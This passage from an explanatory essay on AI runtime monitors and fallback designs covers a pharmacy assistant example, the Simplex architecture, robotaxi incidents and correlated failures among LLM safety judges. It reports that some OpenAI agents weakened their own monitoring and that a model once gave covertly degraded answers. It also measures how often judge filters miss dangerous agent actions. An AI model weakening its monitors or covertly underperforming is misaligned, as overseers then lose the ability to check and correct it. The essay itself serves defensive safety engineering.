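The same assumption is much harder to meet for the pharmacy. The ten questions a day about grains make up 1 in 100,000 requests, which is 3,650 times the pharmacy's limit, so a monitor would have to flag nearly all of them as unfamiliar. One common method turns each question into a list of numbers and measures how far it lies from the training questions. But "how many grains can I take?" differs from an ordinary question by only one word, so this method may not flag it.

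A monitor can also estimate how uncertain the model is. Kläs and colleagues count a missed stop sign as a safety violation only if the system doesn't mark its output as possibly wrong. If the camera system misses 4 signs in 1,000 and flags half of those misses, only 2 in 1,000 count as violations, provided that the car responds sensibly to a flag, for example by slowing down. The pharmacy could have the model answer every question twice and compare the doses. This would almost always catch an unlucky "800 mg", because the second answer would be different, but it would miss the error on the question about grains, because the model would make the same mistake both times.

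A robot's physical state is often easier to monitor than its neural network. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe limits on a robot's speed, position and distance from obstacles. These limits work whatever caused the neural network to go wrong, even if nobody anticipated the cause.

To catch harmful sequences of actions, a monitor must keep a record of earlier actions. The pharmacy could add up the doses that the assistant has approved for one customer in the past 24 hours and compare the total with the daily maximum. For an agent that handles prescriptions, a programmer could write a rule that blocks messages outside the company after the agent has opened a medical record. Opening the record and sending the message may each be harmless alone, so a filter that checks only one action at a time would allow both.

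The pharmacy can also monitor how often its own filter raises flags. This kind of monitor is good at detecting a large increase in failures but poor at detecting a small increase in a rare one. The filter in the earlier example raises about 21 flags an hour. If traffic is steady, an alarm set at 40 flags an hour will go off by chance only once or twice a year. If a bad update raised overdoses from 10 to 1,000 a day, the filter would raise about 61 flags an hour and almost certainly trigger the alarm within the first hour. About two overdoses would have got past the filter by then. But if overdoses rose from 10 to 20 a day, the filter would raise only 0.4 more flags an hour, too few to notice.

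### The time budget

An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act on it:

*time to detect + time to switch + time the fallback needs < time until harm*

A monitor that waits for a system to break a safety rule can raise the alarm too late. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't yet broken the rule "don't touch the wall", but no fallback can prevent the crash. They call such situations inevitable collision states.

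The pharmacy has more time in some ways. If it holds an answer until the filter has finished, it can replace the answer at no risk to the customer. Once the customer has read "take 800 mg", the pharmacy may have a few minutes to send a correction. After the customer has swallowed the tablets, only medical help can be useful.

### The Simplex design

Control engineers have a well-developed method for acting before it is too late, called the Simplex architecture. According to Nesti and colleagues, its original purpose was to let engineers safely test new, complicated controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody fully trusts, a simple controller that engineers can analyse, and a decision module that switches between them. At every check:

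1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module reads the state of the system, such as its speed and position.
3. It works out whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if it took over at the next check instead of now.
4. If so, the proposed action goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately.

Suppose a neural network drives a car towards a wall at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour. The simple controller can only brake, which slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. A car with speed *v* and deceleration *a* needs *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so this car needs 400/16 = 25 metres.

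Switching at 25 metres would be too late. If the module checks the car every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, the car may travel for 0.3 seconds before it starts to slow down. In the worst case, the neural network spends that time accelerating at 3 metres per second squared:

- Distance covered before braking: 20 × 0.3 + ½ × 3 × 0.3² ≈ 6.1 metres
- Speed when braking begins: 20 + 3 × 0.3 = 20.9 metres a second
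- Braking distance: 20.9² / 16 ≈ 27.3 metres
- Total: 33.4 metres

The decision module therefore has to switch when the wall is 33.4 metres away. The code for this is short:

```
def choose(distance, speed, proposed):
    travel = speed * 0.3 + 0.5 * 3 * 0.3**2
    braking = (speed + 3 * 0.3)**2 / (2 * 8)
    if distance <= travel + braking:
        return "brake"
    return proposed
```

A tester can check this rule just inside and just outside its boundary, as with `check_dose`. The rule doesn't refer to how the neural network works, so its safety argument still holds after the developer retrains the network. Hobbs and colleagues list this among the main advantages of such designs. They also warn that developers still need some confidence in the complex controller. A network that made the car brake every minute would be of little use, even if the car was safe.

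The argument does depend on the brakes and the road. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the switching distance nearly doubles:

| Speed | Braking distance alone, dry | Switching distance, dry | Switching distance, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.3 m | 10.6 m | 18.0 m |
| 20 m/s | 25.0 m | 33.4 m | 60.7 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.3 m | 68.8 m | 128.5 m |

A proof based on the dry-road figures would not apply to the car on a wet road. Using the wet-road figures all year would be safe, but on dry days the car would brake for walls it could easily have avoided.

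Real obstacles also move, and *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a system that accounts for this. It calculates every position a car could reach and switches controllers if any of them overlaps with an obstacle or a position that another vehicle could reach. The paper calls the switching logic the key challenge of the design. The simple backup controller can be a problem too, because braking is easy to analyse but many better backups are not. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof that the backup is safe with checks made while the system runs. In their simulations, this prevented collisions between F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

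### Handing control back

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, point out that in the traditional Simplex design, the simple controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. A car that brakes to avoid a wall and then never moves again is safe but useless. Their own design later returns control to the neural network and uses the incident to retrain it. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) applies Simplex to robots that follow a path, and hands control back once the system is safe and stable.

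The short program above hands control back to the neural network as soon as its condition is no longer true. If the car was holding a steady speed when the brakes came on, it will have slowed to about 10 metres a second by then and be roughly 11 metres from the wall. The network may then accelerate towards the wall, and the brakes come back on. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and note that it can wear out machinery and annoy passengers. A latched design avoids it by keeping the simple controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as that the car has stopped and a person has checked it.

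### Simplex in an F-16 and a rover

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16s in 2014, uses this design with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The simple controller performs only one manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. The software continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now, and starts the manoeuvre when that path would come too close to the terrain. It then stays in control until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

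In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was shouting over the radio for the third time when the system pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The engineers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", because a pilot who didn't trust the system could switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false alarm would probably make pilots switch it off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The engineers concluded that the system wouldn't bother an alert pilot if it acted only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before its manoeuvre would start too late to clear the ground. Lift doors should instead reopen at the slightest sign of a person,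 since a false alarm delays people by only a few seconds and they can usually take the stairs.

A fallback also needs to detect when its own information is bad. If the F-16's navigation system failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the software doesn't start the manoeuvre when a system it relies on has failed.

Nesti and colleagues applied Simplex to a small rover and to a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. They divided one computer into two isolated parts. The untrusted part ran the neural network, while the other handled the sensors and motors and ran the monitor and simple controller. The simple controller could take over if the network's command was bad or late. Late commands are a common problem because the time neural networks take on ordinary hardware varies. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*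 (2026) recommends Simplex for newer robots and vehicles too, with alarm thresholds based on the failures developers find in testing.

The pharmacy can copy the structure, with its language model as the complex controller, the table of label doses as the simple one, and the filter switching between them. However, the pharmacy can't use the same proof, because no equation measures how close a sentence is to causing an overdose, and the filter is a learned classifier with its own miss rate.

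### Choosing a fallback

Braking suits a car approaching a wall. The pharmacy has several options, and each has its own weakness:

| Fallback | At the pharmacy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | "Please ask a pharmacist" | The customer may guess instead |
| Ask a person | A pharmacist checks the answer first | People are slow, and may all be busy |
| Stop | Switch the assistant off | Everybody loses the service |
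| Undo | Send a correction | The customer may already have taken the dose |
| Hand over | A table lookup answers instead | It can answer only simple questions |

Even the refusal isn't always safe. "Please ask a pharmacist" is a reasonable reply to someone with a headache on a weekday morning, but it could waste vital time for a parent whose child has just swallowed a whole packet of medicine at two in the morning. That parent needs the number of a poison centre. The fallback message should therefore include an emergency number, which does no harm when it isn't needed.

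### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic chose the last option in the table for Claude Fable 5. At launch, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests, and users were told of the switch. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was far better for users than a refusal. Each false alarm therefore did less harm, so the company could launch with filters that caught almost every biology question. Otherwise, Anthropic said, it would have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the filters.

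Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains the current rules for falling back to another model. Flagged questions about biology go to Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback. When the model switches, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back, so the design is latched, but the user decides when to release it. Switching back may not last, because the flagged request stays in the conversation and can trigger the filter again. The filters also check files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger them. Opus has its own filters and may block the request too.

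The August 2026 revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. Fable now answers many more everyday questions, such as what a laboratory result means, but still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but published no miss rate with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether it now misses more of them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that a later update could cut cybersecurity interventions per session by roughly 60 percent for some users. The head of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that its users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

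Handing over to a weaker model is safer only when the danger comes from what the stronger model can do. Opus is a good fallback for questions about viruses because it is less able to explain how to make them. It would be a poor fallback for the pharmacy, where it would probably make more mistakes about doses. The pharmacy needs a more reliable fallback, such as the table, even if it can do far less.

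Anthropic initially handled requests differently when Fable detected work on building advanced AI models: it gave a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. AI researchers were furious, and Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy the day after the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that hiding the safeguard let it ship sooner. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for gaps, while an invisible one can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. Flagged requests of this kind now go visibly to an Opus model.

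The reasoning about attackers makes sense, but a hidden fallback leaves honest users worse off than a refusal would. A programmer who gets a poor answer without a notice may build on it, and won't know there was a false alarm to report. If the pharmacy's assistant gave vague answers whenever its filter fired, without telling customers why, they would assume those were the best answers available.

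Anthropic also had to suspend Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for everyone. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using the two models, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It restored access on July 1. The pharmacy would face the same choice if it learned that the doses for one medicine were wrong but couldn't tell which questions were about that medicine.

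### The car that pulled over

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but also hit her. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what followed from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. Times run from the car's first contact with the pedestrian:

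| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see the car already moving |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The car was carrying out its fallback response to a collision. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software in many cases pulled the car out of traffic after a collision, and in others kept it where it was. This time the software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet, but one of its wheels began to spin against the pedestrian's body. A check on the car's motion detected the wheel slip and ended the manoeuvre, although the software never detected that somebody was trapped.

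The industry calls such a stop a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the risk is minimal only relative to the alternative. Pulling over is safer than staying stopped in traffic if the road beside the car is clear, but much more dangerous if a person is underneath. The software had to distinguish between these situations after a crash, when its sensors were least able to detect the difference. Koopman recommends that a car should not move until it has located all nearby pedestrians, including any underneath it.

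The car also moved too soon. It waited only a twentieth of a second, though remote staff connected within five seconds. A longer wait would have briefly delayed other drivers. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured quick action because the public had criticised it for stranded cars that blocked traffic. If so, Cruise's attempt to prevent stranded cars made it more likely that a car would move when it should have stayed still.

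Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 cars. If each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet could have one such collision every three and a half months to three years. Although every car ran the same collision software, Cruise didn't pause its driverless fleet until October 26, more than three weeks after the crash that led to the recall. It then changed the software so that a car would stay still in a similar crash.

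### When every car needs help at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for replies added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

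*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a March 2026 hearing, describes the consequences of a power cut. Over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, though that figure may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. Robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

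Having cars ask a remote worker for help had worked in smaller power cuts, but it can suddenly fail when requests arrive faster than the workers can handle them. For example, a fleet of 1,000 cars might have ten remote workers, with each car asking for help once every ten hours and each request taking three minutes. The workers receive 100 requests an hour and can handle 200. If a power cut makes each car ask once an hour, the workers receive 1,000 requests an hour, and after the first hour a new request has to wait four hours.

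Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. Some cars might therefore not have reached a remote worker, however many were on duty. Stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate case. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. That seems fair, but the software determines how many requests a car makes, so the two are hard to separate.

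Waymo's remedy was partly to start giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively and request remote help less often. This shortens the queue of requests but also removes a check, so a car is more likely to act on a mistake about a junction. At the hearing, Waymo also described a system for handling urgent problems first but declined to disclose how many remote workers it has per car. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who thinks the government should regulate remote assistance.

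The pharmacy could overload its staff in the same way. On a normal day, its filter refers about 500 customers to a pharmacist. If the label database failed and the assistant referred everybody, about 42,000 customers an hour would need help. At five minutes each, that would take about 3,500 pharmacists. The pharmacy therefore needs a second fallback that requires no staff, such as a recent copy of the label table, and should keep its pharmacists for urgent questions. It should also rehearse switching to this fallback, since normal operation at about 500 referrals a day would not reveal the problem.

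### Fallbacks for software agents

A software agent can usually pause more safely than a car. If the pharmacy's agent stops halfway through writing a report, nobody is harmed. Anthropic's users can choose to have a flagged request pause the conversation instead of moving to a weaker model, including in Claude Code, its programming agent. But an agent that has cancelled a customer's old prescription should not pause before creating the new one, because the customer would be left without a prescription. Database programmers solve this problem with transactions, which group changes so that either all of them happen or none do. The agent should pause before or after such a group.

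Reversible actions give the monitor more time. The pharmacy can have its agent mark a record as deleted and erase it a month later, save a copy of every file before changing it, and hold outgoing messages for ten minutes. If the monitor usually takes two minutes to detect a problem, a ten-minute delay usually leaves a person time to cancel the message. A refund mostly reverses a payment. The pharmacy cannot reverse a leak of medical records or a message that a customer has already acted on.

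Human approval suits irreversible actions, as long as there aren't too many. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks a day with 20 actions each, and checking an action takes 30 seconds. Approving all 20,000 actions would take 167 hours a day. If only 1 percent of them are irreversible, approving those takes an hour and 40 minutes, and the person has a better chance of staying alert. The approval screen should show the recipient, dose or amount taken from the command the software is about to carry out, because a summary by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake. If nobody responds, the software should treat that as a refusal, and the agent should continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

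The agent must not be able to tamper with its monitor. According to ABC News, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. Nesti and colleagues guard against this in their rover by running the monitor in a separate part of the computer that the neural network can't alter. The pharmacy can run its monitor under a different account from the agent's, give the agent no permission to change the monitor's settings or logs, and have the software block the agent's actions whenever the monitor stops reporting.

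## Adding up the protection from several safeguards

The pharmacy's first filter misses 5 percent of the 3,650 overdoses a year, or about 183. Suppose the pharmacy adds a second filter with the same miss rate. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.25 percent, which would leave about 9 overdoses a year.

That sum is right only if the filters are independent, meaning that an overdose the first filter misses is no harder for the second to catch than any other. The formula that always holds is

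*share both miss = (share the first misses) × (share of those that the second also misses)*

| Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses | Overdoses reaching customers per year |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 9 |
| 50% | 91 |
| 100% | 183 |

Even the best of these results is nine times the pharmacy's limit, and there is a good reason to expect something worse. Some overdoses are harder to spot than others, whichever filter is looking. Suppose 90 percent of overdoses state a number of milligrams, and each filter misses 1 percent of them. The other 10 percent are vague, such as "take a couple more", and each filter misses 41 percent of those. Each filter's overall miss rate is then 5 percent:

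- One filter misses: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05
- Both filters miss: 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 0.017

About 62 overdoses a year get through instead of 9, nearly all of them vague, even though the filters' misses are unrelated within each group. If the filters were independent overall, a third would bring the total below one a year, but the pharmacy would need seven of these. Seven filters that each wrongly flag 0.05 percent of answers could together flag up to 3,500 good answers a day.

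Adding more similar filters won't stop failures that have a common cause, meaning one that makes several safeguards fail on the same case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu, an Indian language, written in another script. If the input filter can't read it, the output filter probably can't either. If one overdose in 1,000 occurs in such a conversation, three or four a year will reach customers however many similar filters the pharmacy buys.

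### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The combined system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results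 with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives about 127 as the number of such tests expected if the programs failed independently.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the first shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they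 had corrected after an earlier experiment. They concluded that extra versions may help less than the theory predicts, not that extra versions are useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 predicted. Using different languages did little to prevent this. Among 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

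Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per program in the million tests to an average of 131 per group of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Voting helps much less when most of the programs make the same mistake.

### Why a long test cannot settle it

Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can show that two particular safeguards are independent at the failure rates that aircraft require. Suppose each of three versions of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and shared failures occur once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably contain no shared failure. Engineers might then assume independence and calculate a system failure rate of about 3 in 10 billion hours, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher.

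An experiment can disprove that safeguards fail independently if shared failures are common enough to see, but it can't confirm independence when shared failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli point out that the only direct remedy is to measure the shared failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

If the pharmacy allows at most one overdose a year, both filters may miss no more than 1 overdose in 3,650. By the rule of three, it would need to test the filters on about 11,000 overdoses without both missing the same one. At ten overdoses a day, that takes three years, as long as testing the whole assistant by counting. An altered copy of the model could produce 11,000 overdoses much faster, but the result would cover only the kinds of overdose that the copy produces.

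### Shared mistakes among language models

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so one may not catch another's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two excellent filters may therefore each miss less than two mediocre ones, but have a larger share of their misses in common.

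Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

Voting among models helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model knew the answer, but voting could not identify which one. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that voting had a modest benefit for programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five versions raised average reliability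 from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 percent of the gain possible if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from one model, that share was below 30 percent.

Other researchers measured the correlation *r* between models' errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. When *n* answers have the same correlation with one another, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent answers:

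*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)*

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors. At that correlation, thirty answers were about as informative as 1.65 independent ones, and adding more answers could not raise that number above 1.7. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

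Even measured correlations between pairs of safeguards can give a misleading estimate of how often many safeguards will fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all of them were wrong on the same 3.3 percent of questions. A standard statistical model, given the average correlation between pairs, predicted 0.11 percent. A pharmacy that has measured how often each pair of its filters fails together therefore can't calculate from those measurements how often four of them will fail together.

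Most of these experiments used exam questions, estimates or code. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) comes closer to the pharmacy's problem because it tests filters that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. The test included 560 actions that the filters should have blocked. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5 percent of them. If their misses had been independent, 1.1 percent of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2 percent did. Each judge therefore missed about half of the actions that the other missed, as in the middle row of the pharmacy's table. Combining judges from different companies worked little better.

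Yang also tested a filter made of 174 written patterns. It missed 13.4 percent of all the actions and about 12 percent (7 of 59) of those that one of the Claude judges had missed. Together, the filter and that judge missed 1.3 percent of the actions, close to the 1.4 percent expected from multiplying their separate miss rates.

This result is encouraging, though seven cases are too few for a precise estimate, and Yang stresses that finding no dependence does not establish independence. The patterns missed 52.9 percent of a separate set of actions, which involved subjects they did not target, such as cloud computing. A safeguard still has to catch a good share of failures by itself, even if its misses are unrelated to those of the other safeguards.

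### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why multiplication is easier to justify for the pairing described earlier, a complex system with a very simple backup. They call the complex system channel A and the backup channel B, and ask how likely it is that B has any fault at all, instead of how often B fails:

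1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect B never fails, so a system failure requires that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. The chance of a system failure is then at most *P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)*.

The last step also needs independence, but of a different kind. When one filter misses an overdose, that overdose is probably a difficult one, so another filter is more likely to miss it too. But whether B has a fault does not vary from one demand to the next, so if engineers already know how often A fails, learning that it failed on this demand gives them no information about B.

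For two channels that both sometimes fail, the correct formula has an extra term, the covariance, which measures how far the same demands are difficult for both:

*P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance*

In the example with vague overdoses, the product is 0.0025 and the covariance is 0.0144, nearly six times as large. Engineers seldom know the covariance, but Littlewood and Rushby's bound avoids it by assuming that an imperfect B is useless. Burns and Littlewood write in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* that adding a safeguard with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect reduces the failure rate by a factor of at least 1,000.

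The estimates behind the two numbers can still be linked. If A fails in testing because its designers misunderstood the requirements, B's designers may have misunderstood them as well. Littlewood and Rushby cover such doubts with a separate term, *C*, for causes common to both channels:

*P(system fails) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)*

In their example, *C* is 1 in 100,000, A fails once in 1,000 demands, and B has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, so the total is 2 in 100,000. If better engineering reduced the figures for A and B to 1 in 10,000 each, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000. British nuclear guidance recommends that nobody claim a figure below 1 in 100,000 for common causes.

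The argument requires channel B to be simple enough for engineers to examine completely and to share as little machinery with A as possible. "Perfect" means that B never allows the harm. Matching its specification is not enough, because the specification may be wrong. A single failure in the final tests disproves the claim that B is perfect, and the engineers have to replace the channel.

Even a proof leaves some doubt. Burns and Littlewood describe a timing analysis for a car data network that researchers "proved" correct in 1994. Manufacturers had used it for at least 20 million cars before somebody found a flaw in 2007. The flaw would not have made messages late in practice, but it shows why the estimated chance of imperfection should not be zero. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible.

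A learned filter can't serve as channel B. A filter that misses 5 percent of overdoses is certainly imperfect, so the second factor in the bound, the probability that channel B is imperfect, is 1. The bound is then no lower than the model's own failure rate.

### The dose check as channel B

The code that compares the model's number with the label is a much better candidate. Suppose, as before, that nine of the ten daily overdoses answer direct questions about the maximum dose, and that all of those answers pass through the code. That makes 3,285 overdoses a year for the code to stop:

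| Chance that the check is imperfect | Bound on overdoses per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 |

As before, these are averages, and most likely nothing gets through.

The comparison is easy to test and even to prove correct, but the label table is a bigger problem. If it has 5,000 entries and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one is wrong, so the pharmacy can't claim that the whole table is perfect. It could make a separate claim for each medicine, but then errors in the table and the model may not be independent, because a confusing label could mislead both the person who copied it and the model that learned from it. The table must still be correct if the code supplies the dose instead of checking the model's number.

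Common causes also matter more at the pharmacy than at a reactor. A value of 1 in 100,000 for *C* may be acceptable for a shutdown system that is seldom needed, but with a million requests a day it would allow ten failures a day, as many as the assistant produced at the start. The pharmacy would notice quickly if every answer were wrong. A common cause that affects few requests is a harder problem. If the model confuses two medicines and so lets an overdose past the check once in 10 million requests, that alone causes about 37 overdoses a year. Taking the medicine's name from the customer's order would remove many of these errors.

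Leaving such mix-ups aside, the pharmacy can now add up its protection:

| Type of answer | Overdoses per year before safeguards | Safeguards | Overdoses per year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 3,285 | Dose check with a 1-in-1,000 chance of imperfection | 3.3 |
| Free text | 365 | Two filters, the second missing half of the first's misses | 9 |
| Total | 3,650 | | about 12 |

This is probably optimistic, because it assumes the first filter still misses only 5 percent when free text is its sole input.

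Further training could reduce the total, but training is a safeguard too, and it may fail on the same cases as the filters. In the earlier example with two filters and no dose check, about 62 overdoses a year got through. Suppose training removed every overdose stated in milligrams and none of the vague ones. The model would produce 90 percent fewer overdoses, but about 61 a year would still reach customers, because the filters already caught nearly all the overdoses that training removed.

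### Choosing and testing the second safeguard

A second safeguard adds most when it uses different information or a different method. Suppose the assistant writes "take two", and the first filter misses the overdose because it has no information about the tablets' strength. A filter from another company that checks the same text will probably miss it too. A better second check would take the strength from the customer's order, multiply it by the number of tablets and compare the result with the label.

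The pharmacy should then test the second filter on the cases that the first one missed. If it has collected 1,800 real overdoses without relying on the first filter, that filter will have missed about 90. Running the second filter on those 90 measures the share that it also misses. If it misses 45, the pharmacy can estimate that share at 50 percent, give or take about 10 percentage points.

A safeguard's score on all cases is a poor measure of how much it adds to other safeguards. Yang added rules about cloud services to the written patterns, which cut the patterns' own miss rate by 20 percent. But the judges had already caught almost everything the new rules caught, and the rules stopped none of the actions that had gotten past any group of three judges.

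One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4 percent if those referrals count as catches and 9.8 percent if they don't. The pharmacy should count a referral as a catch only if a pharmacist will be there to review it.

To find common causes of failure, engineers can list everything that two safeguards share, such as the label table, the definition of an overdose, the underlying model, the server and the staff on duty. They can then make each item fail in a test copy of the system and see whether anything still stops an overdose. For example, they might double one medicine's limit in the label table. If the filters and the dose check all use that table, none of them will block a dose of twice the correct limit.

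The way safeguards are connected can also be a common cause of failure. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. Littlewood and Rushby explain that the aircraft put the healthier of its two fuel computers in charge, but that computer could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate device also measured the fuel and could raise a low-fuel warning, but the warning system used its signal only if both fuel computers had failed. The investigators recommended that this device always be able to trigger the warning. The pharmacy should likewise let each safeguard block an answer by itself, even when the others detect no problem.

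## Testing on real use, before and after release

The pharmacy's estimate of about 12 overdoses a year depends on failure rates and miss rates measured in tests, which may differ in real use. The pharmacy can check the estimate by writing down a forecast before release and comparing it with a count afterwards. OpenAI has done this for several of its models and published the errors as well as the successes.

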